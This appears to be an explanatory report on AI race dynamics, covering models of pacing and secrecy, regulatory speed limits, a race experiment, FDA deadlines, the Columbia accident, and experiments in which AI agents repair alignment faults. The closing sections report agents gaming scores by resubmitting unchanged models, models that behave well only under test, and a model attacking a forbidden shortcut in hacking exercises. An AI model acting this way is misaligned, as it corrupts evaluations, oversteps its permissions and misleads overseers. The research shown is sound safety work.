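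Above a second, higher cutoff, racing is no longer an equilibrium. When both companies slow down, each recovers part of its lost profit because its rival grows less too. A leading company that slows down alone recovers nothing. It loses profit growth of (1 − *g*)α and avoids a hazard of λ, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, this cutoff is 0.25. Between the two cutoffs, racing and slowing down are both equilibria.

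| Hazard a year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 5 | Racing only |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2.5 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.2, both companies would be better off pacing, but if each expects the other to race, both race. Fudenberg and Koh show that the companies can be kept pacing by the threat that if either ever speeds up, both will race forever. Their model assumes that each company sees the other's speed perfectly. In practice, a company could mistake one unusually good training run by the other for cheating, and both would then race.

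Pacing also depends on where the companies start. Suppose the hazard is 0.2 and both companies are already the same distance above the threshold. They can pause until safety catches up, but their existing models remain dangerous during the pause. A pause of *T* years followed by pacing is worth 1.67 + 2.33e^(−0.6*T*), which falls below the racing value of 3.3 when *T* is more than about 0.56. The companies would therefore rather keep racing if safety needed more than about seven months to catch up. This gives them a commercial reason to start pacing early, since each company gains less from stopping the further it has run ahead of safety.

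Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive because companies give up less growth by staying at the safe speed. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, pacing is worth 5.3, more than racing is worth at a hazard of 0.1. Pacing then becomes an equilibrium, though racing is one too. Fudenberg and Koh assume that nothing the companies do changes *g*. In reality, a company that slows capability research can move people and computers to safety research, a benefit the model leaves out. Their paper is a preprint, and it doesn't estimate the hazard or the other quantities for any real company.

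### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

Each company can threaten to race if the other speeds up, but the threat works only if they would notice. Companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside sees them, as with the three unreleased Anthropic models that METR learned of in 2026.

Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag *L* between a company's development of a model and its deployment, which is when the rival first sees it. A company can then cheat by racing unseen for the length of the lag, building a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival starts racing too. The rival never closes the gap, so the cheater earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

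With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.2, cheating is worth 5 − 1.67e^(−0.2*L*). With no lag, this equals the racing value of 3.3. It exceeds the pacing value of 4 only when the lag is longer than about 2.6 years, so pacing can hold despite quite a lot of secrecy. At a hazard of 0.16, just above the lower cutoff, a lag of five months is enough to make cheating worth more than pacing.

How much secrecy matters therefore depends on how dangerous racing is. Pacing fails however open the companies are if the danger is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if it is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, a shorter lag can allow pacing to survive, and outside evaluators who report on internal models are one way to shorten it.

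Information about rivals helps in this model, whereas it increased the danger in the older one. In the older model, a team decides once, so it can use what it knows about a rival only to judge how much safety to give up. Companies that can respond to each other can use that information to discover cheating and to reassure each other. This model fits better if a company still has time to respond after it sees what its rival has done. If AI development becomes so fast that a lead of a few months decides the race, the older model may be more accurate.

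### One company's restraint and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race among three companies. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between an AI that automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe at any company destroys the prospects of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize, and each company can improve its chances by arriving earlier.

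When the three companies race, each puts half its computing power into capability research. The period takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, all three must put the same share into capability research, and Gan chooses the share that maximises their joint payoff. The period then takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

The common rule nearly stops capability research, giving it only 0.06% of computing power. Capability still advances, mainly because total computing power doubles every six months. If a common rule could delay the companies by at most a year, the best one would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

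To explain the gap, Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before companies accept it. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). Under the common rule, a month's delay is worth taking if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, the monthly discount rate. A racing company requires a cut of about 0.083, or 33 times as much.

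Of the difference, 0.005 arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The other 0.075 comes from the prize. A company that arrives a year before both of its rivals has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with a third if all three arrive together. Under a common rule, no company gains a head start, so the prize gives them no reason to hurry.

Restraint by one company achieves much less than the common rule because the other two are still racing each other. If one company cuts capability research to 0.06% of its computing power while the other two choose freely, they cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Gan also finds that if the prize were smaller compared with the companies' ordinary value, a little restraint by one would make the others go faster.

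More rivals also make the race faster. With two companies, the period takes about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, it takes under 15 months and the chance is 81%. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% would still leave a 54% chance of catastrophe, partly because companies would respond by putting more into capability research. For this reason, Gan expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, to have little effect on speed.

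These results depend heavily on assumed inputs. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose to put half their computing power into research. The model therefore takes the 18 months as given, rather than predicting it, and calculates how far the pace under a common rule would differ.

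If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the common rule still cuts it to about 4%, but that removes 21 percentage points of risk rather than 69. If it starts below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed speed, because companies facing so little risk would race faster than that even without a prize. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimates of the risk at 5% to 10%, though those estimates do not assume a race at full speed.

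Gan's claim that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold is also open to doubt, because it follows partly from how the model is set up. Each company picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so none can respond when a rival speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the ability to respond makes pacing possible. Gan's finding that one company's restraint achieves little is more robust, since it does not depend on anyone breaking a promise.

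### When delay adds to the danger

The common rule works because slower companies learn more about safety before they reach each level of capability. If they learn little, delay can make things worse, because it prolongs the risk of keeping the current model (the state hazard) without much reducing the risk of moving to a stronger one (the step hazard).

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models the hazard in any month as (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*), where *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and *S* is safety knowledge. Faster progress therefore brings more step hazard each month. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards by the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to *S* halves them.

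Now suppose safety knowledge never grows. Step hazard then adds up to the same total however long a company takes, because the company still has to cover the same distance. State hazard adds up month by month, so a slower company accumulates more of it.

Suppose a company's current models carry a hazard of 0.01 a month, and its next advance takes ten months and carries a step hazard of 0.1 in total. The cumulative hazard is 0.2, which gives an 18% chance of catastrophe. If the company waits ten months first and learns nothing, the cumulative hazard is 0.3 and the chance rises to 26%. If it learns steadily during the wait, so that every hazard has halved by the end of it, the cumulative hazard is about 0.17 and the chance is 16%, only about two percentage points lower than without the wait.

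In general, a short pause lowers the risk if *m* × *A* is greater than *w*, where *m* is the fraction of later hazard that a month's safety research removes, *A* is the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard from each month of waiting. In the example, *w* is 0.01 and *A* is 0.2, so waiting lowers the risk if a month's research removes more than 5% of the hazard ahead. Halving that hazard over ten months means removing about 7% a month, so the wait was narrowly worthwhile.

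In Gan's scenario, pausing at the start reduces risk considerably because the first models are not very dangerous and most of the hazard lies ahead. By about month 16 of 18, the company already has a very dangerous model, and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce. Pausing then to do safety research at the usual rate raises the risk.

This seems to conflict with Amodei's view that researchers learn more from stronger models and so gain more from a later delay. Gan tests this by comparing start dates for a year-long pause. Starting at once remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period. The best date moves to about month nine only if half of the early knowledge also stops being useful as models advance. Even then, the chance of catastrophe is 27% with the later pause, compared with 30% with an immediate pause. Amodei could still be right about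 2023, because Gan's model starts only when AI has automated software engineering.

Some ways of slowing AI development are riskier than others. One proposal would require companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and for safety research. If safety research achieved nothing, this would raise the chance of catastrophe in the scenario by about 5 percentage points, because companies would spend longer with dangerous models. Making companies use older models for their own research would raise the chance by about 17 points, mainly because it would prolong the last and most dangerous part of the period.

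The one exception is a year's pause at the start, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything. Computing power keeps growing while the company waits, so it later spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels.

That result is a good reason to be careful with the model. A company that moves through the dangerous levels faster has less time to detect and repair faults there, but the formula leaves out correction time. In the model, a step carries the same hazard at any speed, given the same safety knowledge. Gan notes that if danger rose more than proportionally with speed, catching up after a pause could add risk.

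### How productive safety research must be

The value of delay therefore depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, and nobody has measured this. Gan asks how much it would have to remove for a regulator to guarantee both that the monthly risk of catastrophe stays under a cap and that each level of capability arrives by a deadline, so that a rival doesn't take the lead.

The cap is a hazard of about 0.049 a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. Reducing it to the cap takes 5.8 halvings. If every computer worked on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, for a total of about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, with 18 months of full-speed development and 12 months of delay.

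The two promises look compatible, but only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. If it were half as productive, each halving would take 5.9 months and all of them together would take more than 34 months, so no plan could keep both promises. The real minimum is higher than 57%, because that figure assumes a company uses every computer for safety, which would leave none for development.

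Gan therefore works out a plan that a company could follow. The company spends a year using all its computing power for safety, then develops its models along the original path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can repeat the original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. Between 57% and 69%, nobody knows whether some other plan would work. At 69%, Gan's plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario.

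Customers get no service for 30 months, and over five years they lose about 13% of the value they would otherwise have received. A version with smaller losses requires the full assumed productivity. It spends seven and a half months on safety alone, and customers lose about 4% of the value over five years, but roughly half of the value in the first two years.

Gan also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. A real company that stopped serving customers would lose the revenue that pays for new computers, so it would probably not have four times as much computing power after the year of safety research. It would then need a larger share of that power for development, leaving less for safety.

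The assumed productivity of safety research is a judgement. The AI Futures Project guessed that regulation under which outside assessors estimate each company's risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this regulation as a year-long pause at the start, during which computing power does not grow, and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to give that result. A month of research at the usual rate would have to remove about 8% of all later hazard. This figure is derived from one guess, and different guesses would give different minimums.

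The calculation also assumes that what researchers learn from early models will still help keep later ones safe. Learning by trial and correction also depends on this, and critics such as Yudkowsky doubt it. If half the knowledge became useless as capability rose, Gan's plan would fail even if safety research were as productive as assumed. Evidence on whether safety methods carry over to stronger models is therefore as useful to a regulator as evidence on how quickly researchers find new methods.

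A cap on monthly risk can also allow a high total risk. A hazard of 0.049 a month for 30 months would produce a 77% chance of catastrophe. The total risk under Gan's plan is much lower because the hazard stays well below the cap for most of the period. A regulator worried about the total risk would need to limit it directly.

Both of Gan's papers are preprints. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all of its output. Anyone can verify the formulas, but the inputs are harder to check because they include the hazard of models that do not exist yet.

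### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator who sets a fixed schedule has to guess in advance how dangerous the technology will be. MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask in their preprint *Technology Speed Limits* what rule works best when a regulator learns about the danger over time and the company may know more than the regulator.

They distinguish learning by doing, in which using or developing more of a technology reveals its effects, from learning by waiting, in which the passage of time reveals them. OpenAI's case for releasing systems in steps relies on learning by doing, and Amodei's case for an extra year or two relies largely on learning by waiting. They assume that nobody can undo an expansion, which makes learning by doing risky, but waiting postpones the technology's benefits.

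A new technology might, with equal probability, bring society a benefit of 10 a year or a harm of 12 a year for five years. Using it fully from the start is worth −5 on average. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is good or bad, waiting is worth 20 on average, because society gets four good years half the time and avoids the harm otherwise. If waiting would reveal nothing, but a year's trial at a tenth of full scale would, the trial is worth 17.5 on average. That figure is lower partly because, in the bad case, the trial's small harm lasts all five years even after use stops.

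The two kinds of learning can also depend on each other. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for a side effect that becomes visible only when a technology is in wide use and enough time has passed, so neither a quick large release nor a long small-scale release would reveal it.

The proposed rule is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level where it would stop expansion if it controlled the technology itself, given its current knowledge, and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The company may expand more slowly than the cap allows, but not faster.

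Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule they consider, including taxes, gives a better worst-case guarantee than the cap. This is because the company in their model is less cautious than society, since it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain. If such a company chooses to stay below the cap, it probably knows something worrying, and society benefits from its restraint too. The regulator therefore does at least as well as if it had set the pace itself, without needing to know what the company knows or how strongly the company wants to go faster.

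Among the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is also the only one that the regulator never has reason to replace, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. This matters because a company will not take a strict policy seriously if it expects the regulator to have good reason to abandon it later. The result also holds when slower expansion gives researchers time to make a dangerous technology safe, as long as harm does not become easier to fix at larger scale.

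The model has only one company, so it does not show what would happen if one country set a speed limit and a rival elsewhere ignored it. It also assumes that the regulator can observe and enforce the limit perfectly. The company may have private information about the danger, but the regulator must know how far the technology has expanded. If the regulator learns about an internal model months after the company finished it, the company has already passed the cap.

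## How people behave under rivalry and deadlines

In economic models of racing, each company weighs the danger against the prize and picks its best move. Real people sometimes copy rivals or try to keep a promised deadline instead, and either habit can make a project riskier without anyone deciding to take more risk.

### A race game with real players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and asked each to act as a company in a race for a new technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which took them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which took them 1.5 steps. Each could see the other's past choices and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

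In each round, players got 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 points each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6. The player who took the most steps won a much larger prize of 100 points, worth £2.

Only players who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in it. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

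The table shows a player's expected points if each player sticks to one choice throughout, calculated from the formulas in the experiment.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the two higher risks, both players do much better if both stay Safe, but a player who expects an Unsafe rival does better by choosing Unsafe too. Either pattern can therefore persist, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the hazard is neither very low nor very high. A player can upset the Safe pattern by choosing Unsafe once and Safe afterwards. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60%, that player wins by half a step while running a risk of under 7%.

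### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, which guards against fitting a theory to the results. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by asking each person to pick one of six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices.

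Both predictions failed. After the first round, people chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time when the maximum was 90% and 55.8% of the time when it was 60%, and their choice of gamble did not predict their behaviour. The researchers then added the 10% group, whose members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is barely significant in a simple comparison and disappears in regressions that control for people's backgrounds. The groups also took part at different times and differed in make-up. South Africans made up 67 of the 97 people in the 10% group but only 24 of the 105 in the 60% group.

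After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to do what their rival had just done. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) were about 1.8 times as high. Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

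Some of this apparent copying may instead reflect pairs that were reckless or careful from start to finish. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.3, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance.

The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

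The effect of falling behind is also hard to separate from the effect of having a reckless rival, because a player usually falls behind when the rival chooses Unsafe more often. An experiment could separate the two by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

The researchers also simulated a population that copies successful strategies, and it reproduced the broad differences between the groups. But the simulation fitted the data best when success only weakly influenced which strategies spread and random changes were common. It therefore gives modest support to the idea that people chose strategically.

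### From a private setback to a shared catastrophe

In this game, only a player who takes the risk and wins can suffer a setback. At a maximum risk of 90%, the best of the simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compared is to start Safe and then copy the rival. This is because a player who does so against an Unsafe rival finishes half a step behind, and so cannot suffer a setback.

A company that falls behind in AI would still be harmed by a catastrophe at its rival if the effects reached everyone, so it has less to gain from holding back alone than a player in the experiment does. But a shared danger also gives both companies a reason to agree on restraint, and the players had no way to talk to each other. The experiment cannot show which effect is stronger.

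The players also risked a couple of pounds in a task of about 20 minutes, and each decided alone, whereas a company has a board, lawyers and staff who can object. A company also knows much less than the players did, since it may learn of a rival's model months late and nobody can give it an exact probability of disaster.

The largest gap in the experiment is that every player had a rival, so the results do not show that competition makes people less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they held competition constant and that their main findings come from the exploratory analysis.

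The experiment gives some reason to think that people respond more to a rival's behaviour than to the size of a danger. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference, even though players could see their current risk on the screen. Players copied caution as well as risk-taking, since a rival's Safe choice made them more likely to switch to Safe. If companies behave like this, visible restraint by one of them could achieve more than Gan's model suggests, because companies in that model cannot react to each other. This is a hopeful reading of a small experiment, but somebody could test it cheaply by letting players make promises and check whether others keep them.

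### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug regulators also have to balance speed against safety, and patients bear the consequences. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency agreed to targets for how quickly it would review new drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. In 2008 the targets were to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or within six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

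Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the FDA's review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal by the manufacturer or regulator and 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. If 1% of other drugs were withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 5% of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn.

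Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the study's data in a letter to the same journal, and the researchers defended their conclusion in reply.

Another possible explanation is that the drugs approved just before the deadline were riskier from the start and might have caused problems under any timetable, since reviewers who have doubts about a drug are likely to use all the time they have. But in that case, drugs approved after a missed deadline, which took even longer, should do at least as badly. Comparing last-minute approvals with these drugs is therefore a better test than comparing them with all other drugs.

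In a 2012 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Daniel Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadline cut into discussion late in the review. This possible mechanism makes the deadline explanation more plausible, but the evidence is still observational because deadlines were not randomly assigned to drugs.

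The study found a problem with drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline. Harvard News Office (2008) described these drugs as "fast-tracked", but some had taken longer to review than drugs approved early. The study does not show that the general fall in review times made drugs more dangerous. A regulator might speed up reviews without harm by hiring more people, while a fixed date may do harm by making reviewers settle their last doubts in a hurry. An AI developer can make the same mistake by shortening its tests to meet a launch date.

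### Schedule pressure before the loss of *Columbia*

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces the decisions that led up to the flight and describes in unusual detail how a deadline can affect safety.

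NASA had set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. The White House and Congress had put the over-budget station programme on probation, and NASA saw meeting the date as the way to regain their trust. The date was realistic when managers approved it in 2001, but a series of delays used up the slack. NASA kept the date, and eventually needed to launch ten flights in under 16 months to meet it.

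Managers accepted more risk to gain extra days by reducing tests and inspections, doing more tasks in parallel and planning work over holidays. Headquarters sent out a screensaver that counted down to the deadline. In monthly briefings to NASA's head, more than half the slides were typically about the days of slack left before Node 2. Even so, by December 2002 the managers expected to miss the deadline by one to two months.

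In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster rocket on another shuttle. NASA had classified every earlier foam loss it knew of from that part as an anomaly. This time managers chose a less serious category and gave engineers until after the next launch to find the cause. They later moved that deadline to after *Columbia*'s launch, so *Columbia* flew before anyone had explained the problem.

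The day after *Columbia*'s launch, engineers saw on film that foam had struck the wing, and staff made three separate requests for images of the wing in orbit. The manager who chaired the mission team asked mostly about what the foam meant for the next flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that when flights follow each other quickly, NASA cannot be sure of finding and dealing with one flight's problems before the next launch. An AI developer is in the same position if it takes longer to correct a model's problems than to release the next model.

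The Board wrote only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. Long before anyone chose the Node 2 date, foam had been violating NASA's own rules on every mission, and engineers and managers had come to see this as normal. The Board also blamed years of budget cuts and NASA's culture. An inquiry into one disaster cannot show how many flights went ahead under similar pressure and returned safely, so *Columbia* is better evidence of how a deadline can lead people to accept risk than of how often it does.

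NASA's managers didn't notice the schedule pressure, or didn't admit to it. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Admiral Gehman, chairman of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, as saying that every manager denied schedule pressure and every worker reported a lot of it. The Board sided with the workers, so anyone checking whether an AI company's pace is harming its safety work should ask the engineers who run the tests as well as the executives.

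After the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission criticised the pressure to fly more often and told NASA to match its flight rate to its resources. NASA stopped flying for 32 months and reorganised its management, but the pressure had returned by 2003, when *Columbia* broke apart. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote most of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's chapter comparing the two accidents, warned that the pressure continued even after the second, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

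### Why software teams release often

Software engineers have learned almost the opposite lesson. Gene Kim, a co-founder of the research group DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment, now part of Google Cloud), writes in his foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that companies once released new software about once a year. They did so because each release was a large, risky operation involving hundreds of manual steps. In 2013, he and his colleagues found that some teams released several times a day, and that reliability seemed to require smaller and much more frequent releases.

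DORA measures a team's speed by how long a change takes to reach users, how often the team releases, and how long it needs to recover from a failed release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned repairs after an incident. DORA's earlier research found that speed and stability often improve together, so speed does not always come at the expense of safety.

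This is mostly survey evidence, and a correlation could have another cause. Well-run teams with good automated tests can release often and would probably have fewer failures at any pace. A badly run team that copied only their release frequency might fail more often.

In DORA's 2024 survey, teams that used more AI delivered software more slowly and less reliably. The 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people linked AI use to faster delivery, but still to more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see speed improve first, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

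Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to weak controls. AI lets a team make more changes, which lead to more failures if the team lacks strong automated testing and quick feedback. Kim gives the example of a trial of AI tools at Adidas. Teams that could test and release their work independently had productivity gains of 20% to 30%, while teams whose work depended on a large shared business system saw little or no benefit.

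Kim concludes that when AI speeds up coding, the methods for checking the code have to speed up too. The survey supports this only indirectly, and it dates from June and July 2025, before much stronger coding agents appeared. Teams may have improved their checks since then, or the checks may have fallen further behind.

### Which errors can be undone

Small, frequent releases work for software because most software errors are easy to notice and reverse. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a year, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious fault. The chance of at least one fault during the year is 63% (1 − 0.99^100), whether the team releases the changes all at once or one at a time. If it releases them all at once, engineers may have to search through all 100 to find the fault. If it releases them one at a time, engineers know which change to suspect and can restore the previous version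 in minutes.

Frequent release can therefore be worthwhile even if it prevents no faults, because it reduces the damage each one does. But if any one of those faults would destroy the company, releasing the changes separately would still leave a 63% chance of disaster, unless the engineers used lessons from the early changes to make the later ones safer.

A regulator can withdraw a dangerous drug, but it may take years to recognise the harm, and withdrawal doesn't help the patients who have already suffered it. The crew of the space shuttle *Columbia* had no older version to go back to. Frequent flights had given NASA plenty of experience with foam breaking off the fuel tank, but NASA took that experience as reassurance because the foam had seemed harmless on more than 100 flights.

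DORA's instability measures would not count a fault like the foam, because they count only releases that need immediate repair or cause an incident. A team could score well on both while its software had a serious, unnoticed fault. This limits how far an AI developer can rely on the software record, since some of the faults it most needs to find, such as a model that behaves well only during tests, may not cause an incident until the harm is large.

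An AI developer makes both reversible and irreversible errors. If a new filter blocks too many harmless requests, users complain within hours and the company can bring back the old one, so daily updates make sense. But the company can't undo the theft of a model or an agent's break-in at another company. The same difference applies to code that AI writes for the company. A bug in a customer's settings page is usually visible and easy to fix, but a bug in the code that monitors the company's own models could hide the incidents that would reveal it.

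## Experiments on finding and fixing faults in models

Some errors are irreversible, so developers have to find and repair the faults that cause them before they do harm. To test how well this works, researchers pick a fault in a model, or deliberately train one in, then apply a repair and compare the model's behaviour before and after. The results are encouraging about how quickly researchers can repair a known fault, but much less so about how long the repair lasts.

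### How quickly AI agents can find a repair

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten faults to repair, all of which public tests can already measure. The faults include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (giving harmful answers to trick prompts) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the user wants).

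Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could see each other's results. Before each run, a second AI model read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the answers of a stronger model.

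The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a repair closed. If a model gives honest answers 60% of the time and a repair raises this to 90%, the repair closes 75% of the gap. For each fault, the agents had to improve the model's results on three to five tests at once. The combined score was the geometric mean across the tests, so an agent gained little by improving the easy tests and neglecting a hard one. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests but only 10% on a third would score 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57%.

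According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test that no agent had seen. The repairs mostly held up in Petri, a tool in which one AI model stages conversations to provoke misbehaviour in another. When agents worked on a single test instead of several, their repairs did not generalise. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had earlier described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

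The repairs probably made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, maths or instruction-following, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell after repair for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance.

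### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten faults. Each person had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, which the team then carried out and scored the same way as the agents' methods.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. This took the agents 6.4 hours on average, and 8.6 hours on the four faults where a human idea scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the ideas of six researchers averaged 20%. The best attempts were much closer, with the agents' best method doing only 20% better than the best human proposal.

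Neither Anthropic nor the research team treats this as a direct comparison, because the people, unlike the agents, could not see their scores and try again. The agents tried about 150 methods per fault, and the best of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Researchers at frontier companies might also have produced better ideas with more time and resources. Chen and colleagues see a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

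The agents did not seem to need human direction, since 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own. They did need supervision, because a monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these cases involved resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. Cheating never produced the method that the team reported, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more strongly driven to raise its score could tamper with the evaluation itself.

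The agents sped up the search for a repair and part of the checking, but not detection, because every fault already had a name and several good tests. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on faults that appear only when an agent works for days, because each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on safety questions that are hard to score, even honest agents could produce convincing research containing mistakes that neither people nor other agents spot. The developer would then wrongly believe it had aligned its next model. Chen and colleagues chose faults with established tests partly to avoid this problem, so their success is weak evidence that automated research would work on the harder questions.

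### Whether a repair carries over to a stronger model

The agents' target models were far weaker than the ones that worry safety researchers, so Chen and colleagues repeated the selected training methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gains held up, but a developer would still have to apply the methods to each new model and check the results again.

A more realistic trial used Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. That version had received some initial training with alignment data, but little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score across all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

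Developers may soon have to rely on a weaker model to repair a stronger one, as in this trial. But the gap in capability here was small, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability and Opus 4.8 scoring 158. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve the same score used in the comparison, and Anthropic's training may have made the released model safer in ways that the ten faults don't cover.

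After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI made repairs and built new tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the more capable GPT-6 Astra on those tests. In one, the models worked on very hard hacking exercises, and OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding computer system. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did.

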